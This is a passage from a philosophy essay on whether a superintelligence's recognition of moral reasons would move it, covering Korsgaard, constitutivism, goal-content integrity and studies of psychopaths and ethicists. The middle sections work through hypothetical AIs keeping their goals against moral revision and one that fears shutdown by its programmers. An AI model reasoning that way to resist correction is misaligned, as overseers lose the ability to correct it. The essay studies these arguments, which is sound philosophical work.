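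We can test the argument on the planner because we know how it works. Its action selector carries out whichever plan has the highest expected yield, and the system never judges that it ought to take the means to its end.

Now suppose a fault makes the selector rank the secret purchase first but carry out the second plan on its list. The planner is then like Korsgaard's being that works out the means but isn't moved to take them. It loses 3.1 million paperclips. An engineer could repair it by reconnecting the list to whatever carries out the plans, without giving it any beliefs about what reason requires.

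A Kantian could say that the repaired planner is moved by a requirement of reason when it carries out the plan at the top of the list. But then being moved takes only a comparison between two numbers, and a machine that makes this comparison may have nothing that would make it respond to requirements about ends. The Kantian could instead say that the planner isn't moved by a requirement, because following one involves understanding it and taking it as an instruction. In that case the planner gets its means right without following any requirement of reason, and the critic can no longer cite it as an example of reason moving a machine. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, hold that reasoning about means is theoretical rather than practical reasoning. That view would fit the planner well, since most of what it does is predict.

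Korsgaard's conclusion is also about which requirements exist. She says that if there are no principles about ends, nothing *requires* anyone to take the means to their ends. A machine under no such requirement could still do so every time, as a thermostat turns on the heating.

Her argument does count against a careless description of the planner. If she is right, a defender of the orthogonality thesis can't say both that the planner is instrumentally rational, in a sense that implies it is acting as it should, and that no requirements apply to its ends. Bostrom doesn't need that sense, because he describes instrumental rationality as a skill, which we can measure by its results.

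### Agency and "shmagency"

Korsgaard might say that the planner has no ends, only a number it maximizes, and so it doesn't really act. This reply belongs to *constitutivism*, the view that the norms of practical reason come from what it is to be an agent. Many philosophers think that belief aims at truth, so that someone who didn't care at all whether a thought was true wouldn't count as believing it. Constitutivists look for something similar in action. Velleman thinks action has a constitutive aim. Korsgaard sees agency as the capacity to constitute oneself, and in her 2009 lecture she defines a reason as a ground for belief or action that the person endorses.

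If responding to reasons is part of being an agent, no agent could recognize its reasons and be moved by none of them, just as nobody could play competitive chess without trying to win at all. This would give the motivational premise a much firmer basis than intuitions about amoralists do.

Realists can't simply borrow Korsgaard's constitutivism, however, because she rejects what she calls substantive realism, on which reasons exist independently of us and we happen to find them when we need them. She thinks truths about reasons depend on minds, although people can still be wrong about them. A constitutivist opponent of Bostrom would have to replace realism with the claim that the nature of agency requires every agent to have certain ends.

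It is also unclear which ends those would be. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, says Kantian views face the problem that determinate normative facts cannot be derived from agency. Suppose, for example, that an agent must be unified, so that its parts don't undo each other's work. A planner running a hundred factories would need this unity, but it could achieve it by ranking every factory's plans by expected paperclips.

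The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from the philosopher David Enoch. Suppose that certain rules are part of what it is to play chess. Someone who doesn't want to follow them can play "shmess", which is like chess but with different rules, and ask why they should play chess instead. Enoch makes the same argument about agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defines a *shmagent* as something that lacks the features that make something an agent but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. If a shmagent is told that it must respond to reasons to count as an agent, it can answer that it doesn't care whether it counts as one. Enoch concludes that the norms of agency have authority only if there is a reason to be an agent, and that agency can't supply this reason.

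*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* replies that agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This is plausible, since parents have duties to their children even if they had no particular reason to become parents. Other constitutivists say that agency is inescapable because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating as an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also defends constitutivism and argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of its norms comes from.

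These replies may save constitutivism as an account of the reasons agents have, but they don't refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that a shmagent be possible and very capable, even if it loses the argument. The appeal to inescapability works, at best, against someone who asks why they should be an agent, and the planner can take the steel without asking that question.

The thesis could be restated to cover a planner that is powerful but isn't an agent. Bostrom's official statement mentions "possible agents", so such a planner may not support it as written, but he also offers the more neutral term "optimization process", which covers systems with nothing like human beliefs and desires. The danger to the bridge would be the same. Bostrom warns that questions about whether a system is rational or justified shouldn't make us overlook systems that fail these standards but are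 still very powerful.

If the planner is reclassified as a non-agent, it might make no sense to blame it for taking the steel. The verdict in its world-model would also need correcting, because requirements that bind agents wouldn't bind the planner. It would know what agents ought to do, much as someone might know the rules of a club they don't belong to. But then the realist objection wouldn't apply to the planner, since nothing would require it to pursue better ends.

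To rule out the planner, a constitutivist would have to show that nothing could predict and plan at a superhuman level without being an agent in the full sense. Such an argument might begin with Korsgaard's view that human beings can't settle what to believe or do without reasons. But she also thinks that other animals lack this kind of reason, and wolves can still hunt. Planning across decades is much harder than hunting, and perhaps it does require a mind that can stand back from its aims and endorse or reject them. Whether it does depends on how planning systems can work, which we can't learn by analyzing the concept of agency.

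## Whether recognized reasons could change or outweigh existing goals

Suppose the realist is right that nothing can recognize a reason without being moved by it to some degree. A superintelligence that wanted paperclips would then also have some motive to do what it recognized as right. This motive might outweigh the goal of making paperclips, or the system might give up that goal after reflection. If neither happened, the system would still take the bridge steel to make paperclips.

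### How strong the new motive would have to be

Suppose plan A yields 1,000 paperclips and has a moral badness of 10, while plan B yields 400 paperclips and has a moral badness of zero. The system recognizes the moral badness of each plan correctly. It scores each plan by its paperclips minus *w* times its moral badness, so *w* is the number of paperclips it will give up to avoid one unit of moral badness. Plan A scores 1,000 − 10*w* and plan B scores 400, so the system chooses B only if *w* is greater than 60.

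With a weight of 50, A scores 500 and the system chooses it. The moral motive is still real, because if A had yielded only 800 paperclips, it would have scored 300 and the system would have chosen B. In the original case, any weight above 0 and below 60 has the same result. The system recognizes the reason and is moved by it, but still does the wrong thing.

The threshold of 60 is the difference in paperclips divided by the difference in moral cost. Unlike a fixed penalty, this kind of motive grows with the seriousness of the wrong. If the system had to choose one of the two plans for ten sites at once, the threshold would still be 60. But a better machine that made 10,000 paperclips by the same wrong would raise it to 960. Doubt about the moral cost would also raise the threshold. If the system thought there was only a 50% chance that A had any moral cost, the expected cost would be 5 and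 the threshold 120. Greater intelligence could help or hurt, since a more intelligent system would find wrongs that yield more paperclips but also better harmless alternatives.

Bostrom had this possibility in mind when he appealed to standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength." In the choice between A and B, the desire for paperclips is overriding whenever *w* is below 60.

A realist might answer that a superintelligence would also discover the right weight, and would know that paperclips are worth nothing in themselves and that *w* ought to be far above 60. But this knowledge would be in the world-model, whereas *w* belongs to the part of the system that chooses. Suppose a system with a weight of 50 considers raising it to 70. It would then choose B in future, which scores 400 by its present weight, over A, which scores 500. It would make the change only if it recognized keeping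 the lower weight as a further wrong, with a moral cost of more than 2 for each such choice. For a system that started with a weight of 10, that cost would have to be more than 50. So a moral motive can sometimes strengthen itself, but a weak one is less likely to.

### Why a system would keep its goal

Bostrom calls the tendency to protect one's present final goals *goal-content integrity*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) includes it among the commonly suggested *convergent* goals, which are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. The original paperclip planner, which has no moral motive at all, would reason as follows:

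1. One available plan is to rewrite the action selector so that it follows the moral verdicts in the world-model.
2. The planner has to compare this plan with leaving the selector alone. It hasn't changed yet, so it compares them by expected paperclips.
3. If it keeps its goal, it will make 60 million paperclips over the next ten years. If it changes, it will make 2 million, because people need a few.
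4. Keeping the goal scores higher, so the planner keeps it.

Knowing that the moral goal is worthier wouldn't affect this comparison.

The argument applies only to final goals. A planner that learned of a cheaper source of wire would change its subgoals at once. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense even more fundamental than survival, since a software agent that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory and finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires even if they are picked at random.

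The argument also assumes that the system decides whether its goal changes. People's aims sometimes change without their deciding, for example after a bereavement, and a realist could say that recognizing a reason changes a goal in the same way. In that case the comparison in step 2 might never take place. But a system that predicted this would have a reason to avoid moral inquiry, just as someone who wants to stay loyal to a cause might avoid reading its critics.

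Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its own final goals on purpose:

- *Social signalling*: others can see the agent's goals and won't make deals with it unless they trust it. The agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so.
- *Social preferences*: others care what goals the agent has, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
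- *Preferences about its own goals*: the agent might already want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.
- *Storage costs*: part of the goal takes up more memory or processing than it is worth, because the situations it covers will probably never arise.

Humans also sometimes change their goals deliberately. Someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to be someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent.

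Only the third exception would let an agent adopt a moral goal because of what the goal is, and it requires the agent to want this already. In the others, the agent changes its goal because of what the change would bring about. In an example from Häggström, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps a paperclip maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximizer refuses, and promises to create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer rewrites its goal because it works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips.

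The new goal is better than the old one, but the maximizer adopts it for the sake of paperclips. A captor that wanted to destroy ecosystems could have forced the opposite change just as easily. Häggström adds that the example seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer and controversial account of rational choice meant partly to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use such cases to challenge Bostrom. They expect a system to change its goal mainly when it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal. In their story, a paperclip maximizer of roughly human intelligence fears that its programmers will turn it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, because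 it would break the promise once it was safe. It changes its goal instead, giving equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. It then no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips, even once it is powerful enough to do so.

In such a case the system's intelligence affects which goal it ends up with. Miller and colleagues conclude that this refutes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They accept that it does not refute a weak version, which requires only that the two can go together in *some* environment. A system far more powerful than everything around it would not need to win anyone's trust. In a crowded and fiercely competitive environment, they expect goals to converge on whatever helps a system survive among its rivals. Those goals would match what morality requires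 only if the rivals happened to reward moral goals.

### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take the means to any goal it has. The agent hasn't yet failed before it abandons the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

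A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up a necessary means. This seems right for means-end reasoning as most people understand it, since failing to take the means is a fault even before the end is lost.

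Rhyss accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that giving it up is irrational. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ how the agent values states now, and *V*ₜ how it will value them at time *t*. The first kind maximizes E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)], so it judges the whole future by its present goal. The second maximizes E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)], so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then.

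The paperclip planner is of the first kind, because it counts all the paperclips a plan would yield, including any made after a change of goal. It will keep its goal whether or not rationality requires it to. An agent of the second kind would be much less stable, but this wouldn't make it moral. It would want to switch to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy.

### Müller and Cannon on reflecting about goals

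Müller and Cannon think that defenders of the orthogonality thesis owe an explanation of why a superintelligence wouldn't reconsider its goals. They reconstruct the standard case for existential risk as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

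They accept both premises, but only if the first is about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence. The conclusion then doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't fix the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a general superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be so dangerous. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things outside the game and realize, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out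 what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can think like the general should also be able to consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program. Defenders of the standard argument suppose that the program could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

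They consider four ways to defend it, and Häggström answers each:

- *Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.* Häggström rejects this, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can do intellectually.
- *They can reflect but would not.* They would certainly reflect on their instrumental goals. How often they would reflect on their final goals is an open question, and may depend on their design.
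- *They would reflect but never revise.* This is roughly Häggström's own view. Because of goal-content integrity, he expects revisions to be rare outside special cases like the ultimatum.
- *They would revise their goals but not act on them.* Häggström rejects this too, because an AI system's goals just are what it acts to achieve.

Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The paperclip maximizer does all its reasoning, including its reasoning about the ultimatum, for the sake of paperclips. This also answers Müller and Cannon's question about the chess program. The program can step back from the board because doing so helps it win, and it can consider whether winning is worthwhile without a motive to stop.

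The four possibilities leave out a step between reflecting on a goal and revising it, in which a system might *conclude* that the goal isn't worth pursuing. The planner reaches this conclusion and still doesn't revise its goal. Häggström sometimes makes his position harder to defend by denying that his machines would reach such a conclusion. He argues that a Go program would reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, because for the program "negative utility" means winning fewer games. A realist won't accept that definition, and the motivational reply doesn't depend on it, because the program can agree that killing everyone is objectively bad and still keep its goal.

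Müller and Cannon consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether such insight is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. In the last two questions, they do not distinguish having no *moral* motivation from having no motivation at all. A machine with no motivation at all might well be harmless, but the planner is motivated to make paperclips.

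### The circularity in Häggström's defence

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström argued in response that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that".

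The problem with this answer is that it fits any change of goal. However often a machine switched goals, one could describe a more complicated goal that it had been following all along. The answer is also somewhat circular, as Häggström admits, because it assumes that final goals are stable.

The same difficulty affects the step-by-step argument for goal-content integrity. In step 2, the planner compares its options by expected paperclips because it still has its old goal. A realist who thinks recognizing a reason immediately weakens the old goal would reject this step. So the argument explains why a system with a stable goal would protect it, but can't prove that every goal is stable to begin with.

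A defender can avoid the circle by describing a mechanism instead of a goal. The planner's action selector counts paperclips, and a new moral verdict doesn't alter how it counts. The defender must still show that a machine built like this could be highly intelligent. AIXI, a theoretical model that learns about its environment and optimizes whatever reward function it receives, helps here. Müller and Cannon agree that AIXI cannot revise that function. No real computer could run AIXI, and they would say that it lacks the ability to reflect on its goals. But it gives the realist the harder task of explaining why adding that ability would have to make the machine's reflections control its actions.

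### Trained goals and inherited desires

Bentham's Bulldog has two replies to Bostrom's appeal to overriding desires. The first is that developers train AI systems and can't simply write values into them, and that if they learned how to, it would be much easier to give the systems good values.

This is a fair point about what people are likely to build. But a goal's origin doesn't determine its strength, and training could leave a system with a strong goal that nobody chose. Dung thinks there is some reason to believe that training fixes the final goals of many current systems independently of their intelligence and reasoning.

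The second reply is that even very strong desires give way to reflection. People have reasoned their way out of aversions that evolution gave them, including some based on disgust. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that someone who cared only about paperclips would likewise see that pleasure was more worth bringing about than paperclips once they experienced it.

Dung considers the related objection that people regularly reflect on their final goals and change them, and offers two answers. The first is that people's final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause, and many people care about their children or their work for its own sake. The second is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be independent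 in machines even if they aren't in people. This answer is stronger, because the orthogonality thesis doesn't require every kind of mind to work like the planner.

Like moral education, reflection on inherited desires seems to draw on motives that people already have. A nurse who learns to ignore her disgust at wounds probably already cared about her patients. Evolution favoured bodies and desires that spread genes, but few people have ever wanted to spread their genes for its own sake, so people didn't have to overcome that goal to use contraception.

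### Mixed and unsettled goals

Actual systems may have less tidy goals than the planner. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to picturing an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal. Agents with several values have to make trade-offs and compromises, or choose partly at random. Language models also adapt to context, and their answers to different prompts can seem to express inconsistent values.

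A recognized reason could have more influence on a system like this. Suppose the system gives moral cost a weight of 40 when its instructions describe it as a production manager and 80 when they describe it as a safety inspector. As a manager, it scores plan A at 600 and plan B at 400, and chooses A. As an inspector, it scores A at 200 and chooses B. It recognizes the same moral cost in both roles, but that cost determines its choice only when it is an inspector.

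If the system noticed the inconsistency, it might try to settle on a single weight, and which one it chose could depend on when it did so. A permanent weight of 40 does better by the manager's scoring because it leads to A, while 80 does better by the inspector's because it leads to B. Goal-content integrity would then give the system a reason to keep whichever weight was in force at the time. This is reassuring if the system starts out with a strong moral motive, since it would have a reason to keep that too.

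A system could also be unsure what its goal is. For example, a system that tries to do whatever is most worth doing might be 90% confident that this is making paperclips. If it learned that paperclips aren't worth making, it would stop. The realist objection describes this system very well, but the system would stop because it was already trying to do what is worth doing. This is the machine in Häggström's answer to Lindenfors.

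Developers might want to build AI systems whose goals can change in response to moral arguments. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect. The essay urges developers to *ensure* that their systems consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, so it treats this openness as something to build in. The risk is that a system that can be argued out of a bad goal might also give up a good one after hearing a clever but bad argument. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

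## Evidence from human beings who know what is right and are not moved

The amoralists in philosophical arguments are imaginary, and philosophers disagree about whether such people are possible. A real person who knew what was right and had no motivation to do it would be harder to dismiss. To support the motivational reply, a real case would have to meet three conditions:

- *Genuine judgment*: the person really thinks the act is wrong, and isn't just reporting that other people call it wrong.
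- *Absent motivation*: the person has no motive at all to act on the judgment. A weak motive that loses to a stronger one doesn't count.
- *Intact ability*: the person reasons, learns and plans normally. Otherwise a realist can blame the missing motive on a cognitive fault that a superintelligence wouldn't have.

If psychologists found someone who knows what is right but isn't moved by it, unconditional internalism would be false. But that wouldn't be evidence for or against objective reasons, since a man who knows he ought to repay a debt may still owe the money even if he doesn't care.

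A clear case of someone who knows what is right and is not moved by it would hurt the realist's position more than finding no such person would help it. This is because the link between judgment and motivation might depend on how human brains work, and so might not hold in other kinds of minds.

### Moral judgment in psychopathy

Psychopathic people seem the obvious group to examine. They typically lack empathy and guilt, lie easily and control their impulses badly. Clinicians usually identify them with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from interviews and official records.

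In 1995, James Blair published an experiment suggesting that psychopaths don't fully understand morality. He compared ten psychopathic inmates of secure hospitals in England with ten other inmates. He told them stories about children who broke moral rules, such as by hitting another child, or conventional rules, such as by talking in class, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would still be wrong but talking wouldn't. The psychopaths said both would still be wrong, and were less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why.

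If Blair was right, psychopaths don't make genuine moral judgments, or at least not normal ones. But the psychopaths he tested were too strict, treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and an inmate who hopes for release has a motive to condemn everything.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this motive. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a version of the task that forced them to choose between the two categories. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but some components of the score and IQ did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

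Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, thinks the new format made the task too easy because the offenders were told that exactly half the acts belonged in each category. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, and the emotional component of psychopathy predicted worse answers. An intelligent offender can pick up the pattern in how other people use moral words, as a student can learn the genders of French nouns without caring about them. This may be a reason to deny that the offender makes genuine moral judgments. It is also roughly what defenders of the orthogonality thesis expect of a machine, since general intelligence improves the answers even without concern for victims.

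The best-known study on the other side is Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010), which compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men who had no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas. In some, he could save several people by harming one at a distance, for example by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley. In others, he had to do the harm in person, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more often than harm in person, and there was no significant difference between the groups on either kind. The groups also scored about the same on a questionnaire about everyday matters such as keeping promises and not stealing, with 276 for the psychopaths, 290 for the other offenders and 286 for the men without convictions.

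We should be cautious about this result for two reasons. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a psychopath who answers like everyone else has not shown that he is right. The study may also have missed a real difference between the groups. On eight of the eleven dilemmas about harming someone in person to help others, the psychopaths accepted the harm more often than the other groups did, and on four of them by 20 to 40 percentage points. Cima and colleagues correctly point out that answers varied too much within each group for these gaps to be statistically significant, but a study with only 14 psychopaths could easily miss a real difference.

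The study's evidence on motivation is indirect. The psychopaths had committed serious crimes, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly during a stressful test. Neither fact shows that they had no moral motive. Their general ability is also uncertain, because IQ scores were available for only seven of them and averaged about 82.

The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you...?", which is about what someone would choose rather than what is right. Tassy, Deruelle, Mancini and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether they *would* harm one person to save others and whether doing so was *acceptable*. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. We would expect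 this pattern if the motivational reply is right. But these were students with higher or lower scores on a personality questionnaire, and their choices were hypothetical, so we have little reason to think that any of them completely lacked moral motivation.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Even this may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Results also varied widely between studies. Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation may be that psychopathic people understand morality and don't care to act on it, but they mention others, including the possibility that hypothetical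 dilemmas are a poor measure of moral understanding. Another difficulty is that they counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit, though many utilitarians would call it the right answer.

A small average difference can also hide a larger one in a particular area. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgments about frightening others but had little effect on those about physically hurting them. Someone who terrifies a stranger without seeing what is wrong with it isn't knowingly ignoring a reason not to do it.

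Psychopathic people may also disagree with everyone else about what is acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which American online workers were asked either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with different personal standards and with a different understanding of society's standards. A person who knows that society condemns fraud but sees nothing wrong with it doesn't meet the condition of genuine judgment.

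Finally, it isn't clear that people who score high on Hare's checklist lack a conscience. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that the checklist predicts a lack of conscience. If they are right, psychopaths are a poor example of people without moral motivation, however good their moral judgment is. The research makes it fairly plausible that people can judge nearly normally while caring much less than most people do, but it doesn't identify anyone who judges normally and doesn't care at all.

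### Patients with frontal damage

Some people lose their concern for social rules after an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for emotion and decisions. A patient known as E.V.R. is probably the best-documented case, according to Blair and Cipolotti's *Impaired social response reversal* (2000). He had been a successful accountant before surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt and divorced, although his intelligence remained well above average.

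Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*, gave E.V.R. tests of social and moral reasoning. He had to think of ways to handle awkward situations, predict their consequences and discuss moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people, so his bad decisions didn't seem to come from forgetting how people ought to behave.

In 2003, Adina Roskies used patients like E.V.R. to argue against internalism. These patients pass tests of moral thinking, so they appear to make moral judgments, yet those judgments don't seem to move them. She also pointed out that most people sweat slightly when they see something emotionally charged, but these patients often don't.

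Björklund and colleagues describe two replies, one by Michael Cholbi and the other by Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine. All three question whether the patients have moral beliefs and whether they lack moral motivation. The doubt about motivation seems more serious. E.V.R. ruined his own finances, which suggests he had trouble acting on any long-term consideration, including his own interests. A dry palm doesn't prove indifference either, since people do many things they think right, such as filling in a tax return honestly, without feeling much.

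The patients' knowledge may also have gaps that reasoning tests don't reveal. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compares 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients did worse than the volunteers at reading emotions from nonverbal expressions. A patient who can explain why it is wrong to humiliate people might not notice when he is doing it.

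E.V.R. also learned right from wrong long before his operation, when his emotions were presumably normal. At most, his case shows that moral knowledge can survive the loss of moral motivation. A realist could still say that nobody can acquire the knowledge without being moved at some stage, and the paperclip planner was never moved.

Antti Kauppinen has a more general worry, which Björklund and colleagues also report. When a patient gives the right answers but doesn't act on them, an internalist will say that he isn't making real moral judgments, and an externalist will say that he is. If both sides do this, the data can't settle the dispute. Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by treating internalism as an empirical theory. Jesse Prinz, for example, draws on research about emotions, child development and psychopathy to argue that moral judgments *are* dispositions to have emotional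 reactions, which motivate us. Björklund and colleagues agree that an empirical theory would need many kinds of evidence, not just a few studies of abnormal minds. But if Prinz's theory is true, it is a discovery about what human moral judgments consist of, and it doesn't show that a machine's verdicts must motivate the machine.

### Railton's hypothesis

Peter Railton proposed in 2020 that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation develop together. A child learning how the world works is also learning what hurts people, what they need and whom to trust, and probably uses much the same mental abilities for all of it. On this view, we should expect people who respond badly to moral considerations to have other cognitive problems too. Railton cites as evidence psychopaths, who do tend to have cognitive deficits.

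This directly challenges the claim that ability is intact, and some of the research supports the challenge. Poor impulse control is part of the usual description of psychopathy. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, psychopathic people can respond to emotional information when they attend to it, but don't appear to use it in later decisions. That looks like a general difficulty in using information, which might explain both reckless business decisions and cruelty.

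However, studies of how psychopathy relates to general intelligence have had inconsistent results. Researchers also recruit many of their subjects from prisons and secure hospitals, where people whose plans failed are overrepresented. A callous person with excellent self-control might run a company for decades and never be studied. Samples of offenders could therefore make callousness and poor judgment look more closely connected than they are.

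If the two abilities do develop together in children, there are at least two possible explanations. Learning about the world might require some concern for others, in which case Railton's hypothesis would apply to any learner. Or children might happen to learn about the world mainly from people they love and depend on, in which case the hypothesis might not apply to a machine that learns in another way. Studies of human beings can't easily separate these explanations, because every child has caregivers.

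### Ethics professors and their students

Ethics professors clearly have the ability and presumably mean what they say. If moral knowledge generally led to moral conduct, we might expect them to behave better than their colleagues.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a 2014 study. They surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments in the United States about matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists did not behave better overall. The gap between judgment and behavior was clearest for eating meat. About 60% of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal,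 compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of the other professors, and these differences in behavior were small enough to be due to chance.

Ethicists condemned eating meat more often than other philosophers did, but they didn't eat detectably less of it. The percentages don't prove that many ethicists knowingly do what they think is wrong, because the 37% who ate meat could all belong to the 40% who didn't call it bad.

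Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where these ethicists disapproved more strongly of eating meat and also reported eating less of it.

An experiment also found that an ethics class affected what students bought. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to a class on the ethics of eating meat or a class on charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants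 for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

This experiment is better evidence about cause and effect than the surveys of professors, because the researchers decided who took which class. Professors choose their own subject, and someone might become an ethicist because they find it hard to live well. The experiment suggests that moral argument can change what people do, at least a little and for a while.

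Internalists and externalists can both explain the result, since most of the students probably disliked cruelty to animals before they took the class. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had made the difference. A realist would need an experiment on students who had never cared about suffering at all, but no university has enough of them to fill a class.

The professors don't lack moral motivation either. An ethicist who feels a twinge of guilt when ordering a steak has a moral motive, but other motives outweigh it. The findings bear more on the strength premise, since they suggest that even people who think about morality for a living often aren't moved enough to act on their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally assume moral judgments motivate us reliably, though some, including David Copp, seriously doubt it.

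### What ordinary people think about unmoved agents

Since no real case clearly meets all three conditions, philosophers often rely on their intuitions about imaginary ones. Those intuitions may reflect theories the philosophers already hold, so some researchers have asked other people for theirs.

Shaun Nichols asked whether psychopaths who aren't motivated by moral requirements can still understand them. Björklund and colleagues report that most of his respondents said yes, which counts against internalism as an account of the ordinary concept of moral judgment. Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) tested intuitions about several kinds of unmotivated people and found little support for the best-known versions of internalism.

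In 2015, Gunnar Björnsson and four colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, tried and failed to replicate Nichols's study, and concluded that its design had several problems. In new surveys, people were more willing to say that an unmotivated agent *understood* that an act was wrong than that the agent *believed* it was wrong. The researchers think most of their respondents had some kind of internalist conception of moral belief.

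That distinction explains some of the disagreement. Many people would probably say the paperclip planner understands that taking the bridge steel is wrong, but hesitate to say it believes this, because "understands" fits its ability to track moral facts while "believes" suggests a sincere judgment. People may also have different concepts of moral judgment, in which case neither side of the debate is wrong about its own concept.

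Surveys like these can help settle what we mean by "moral belief", and so whether it applies to the planner. They can't show whether anyone could build the planner or what it would do with the steel.

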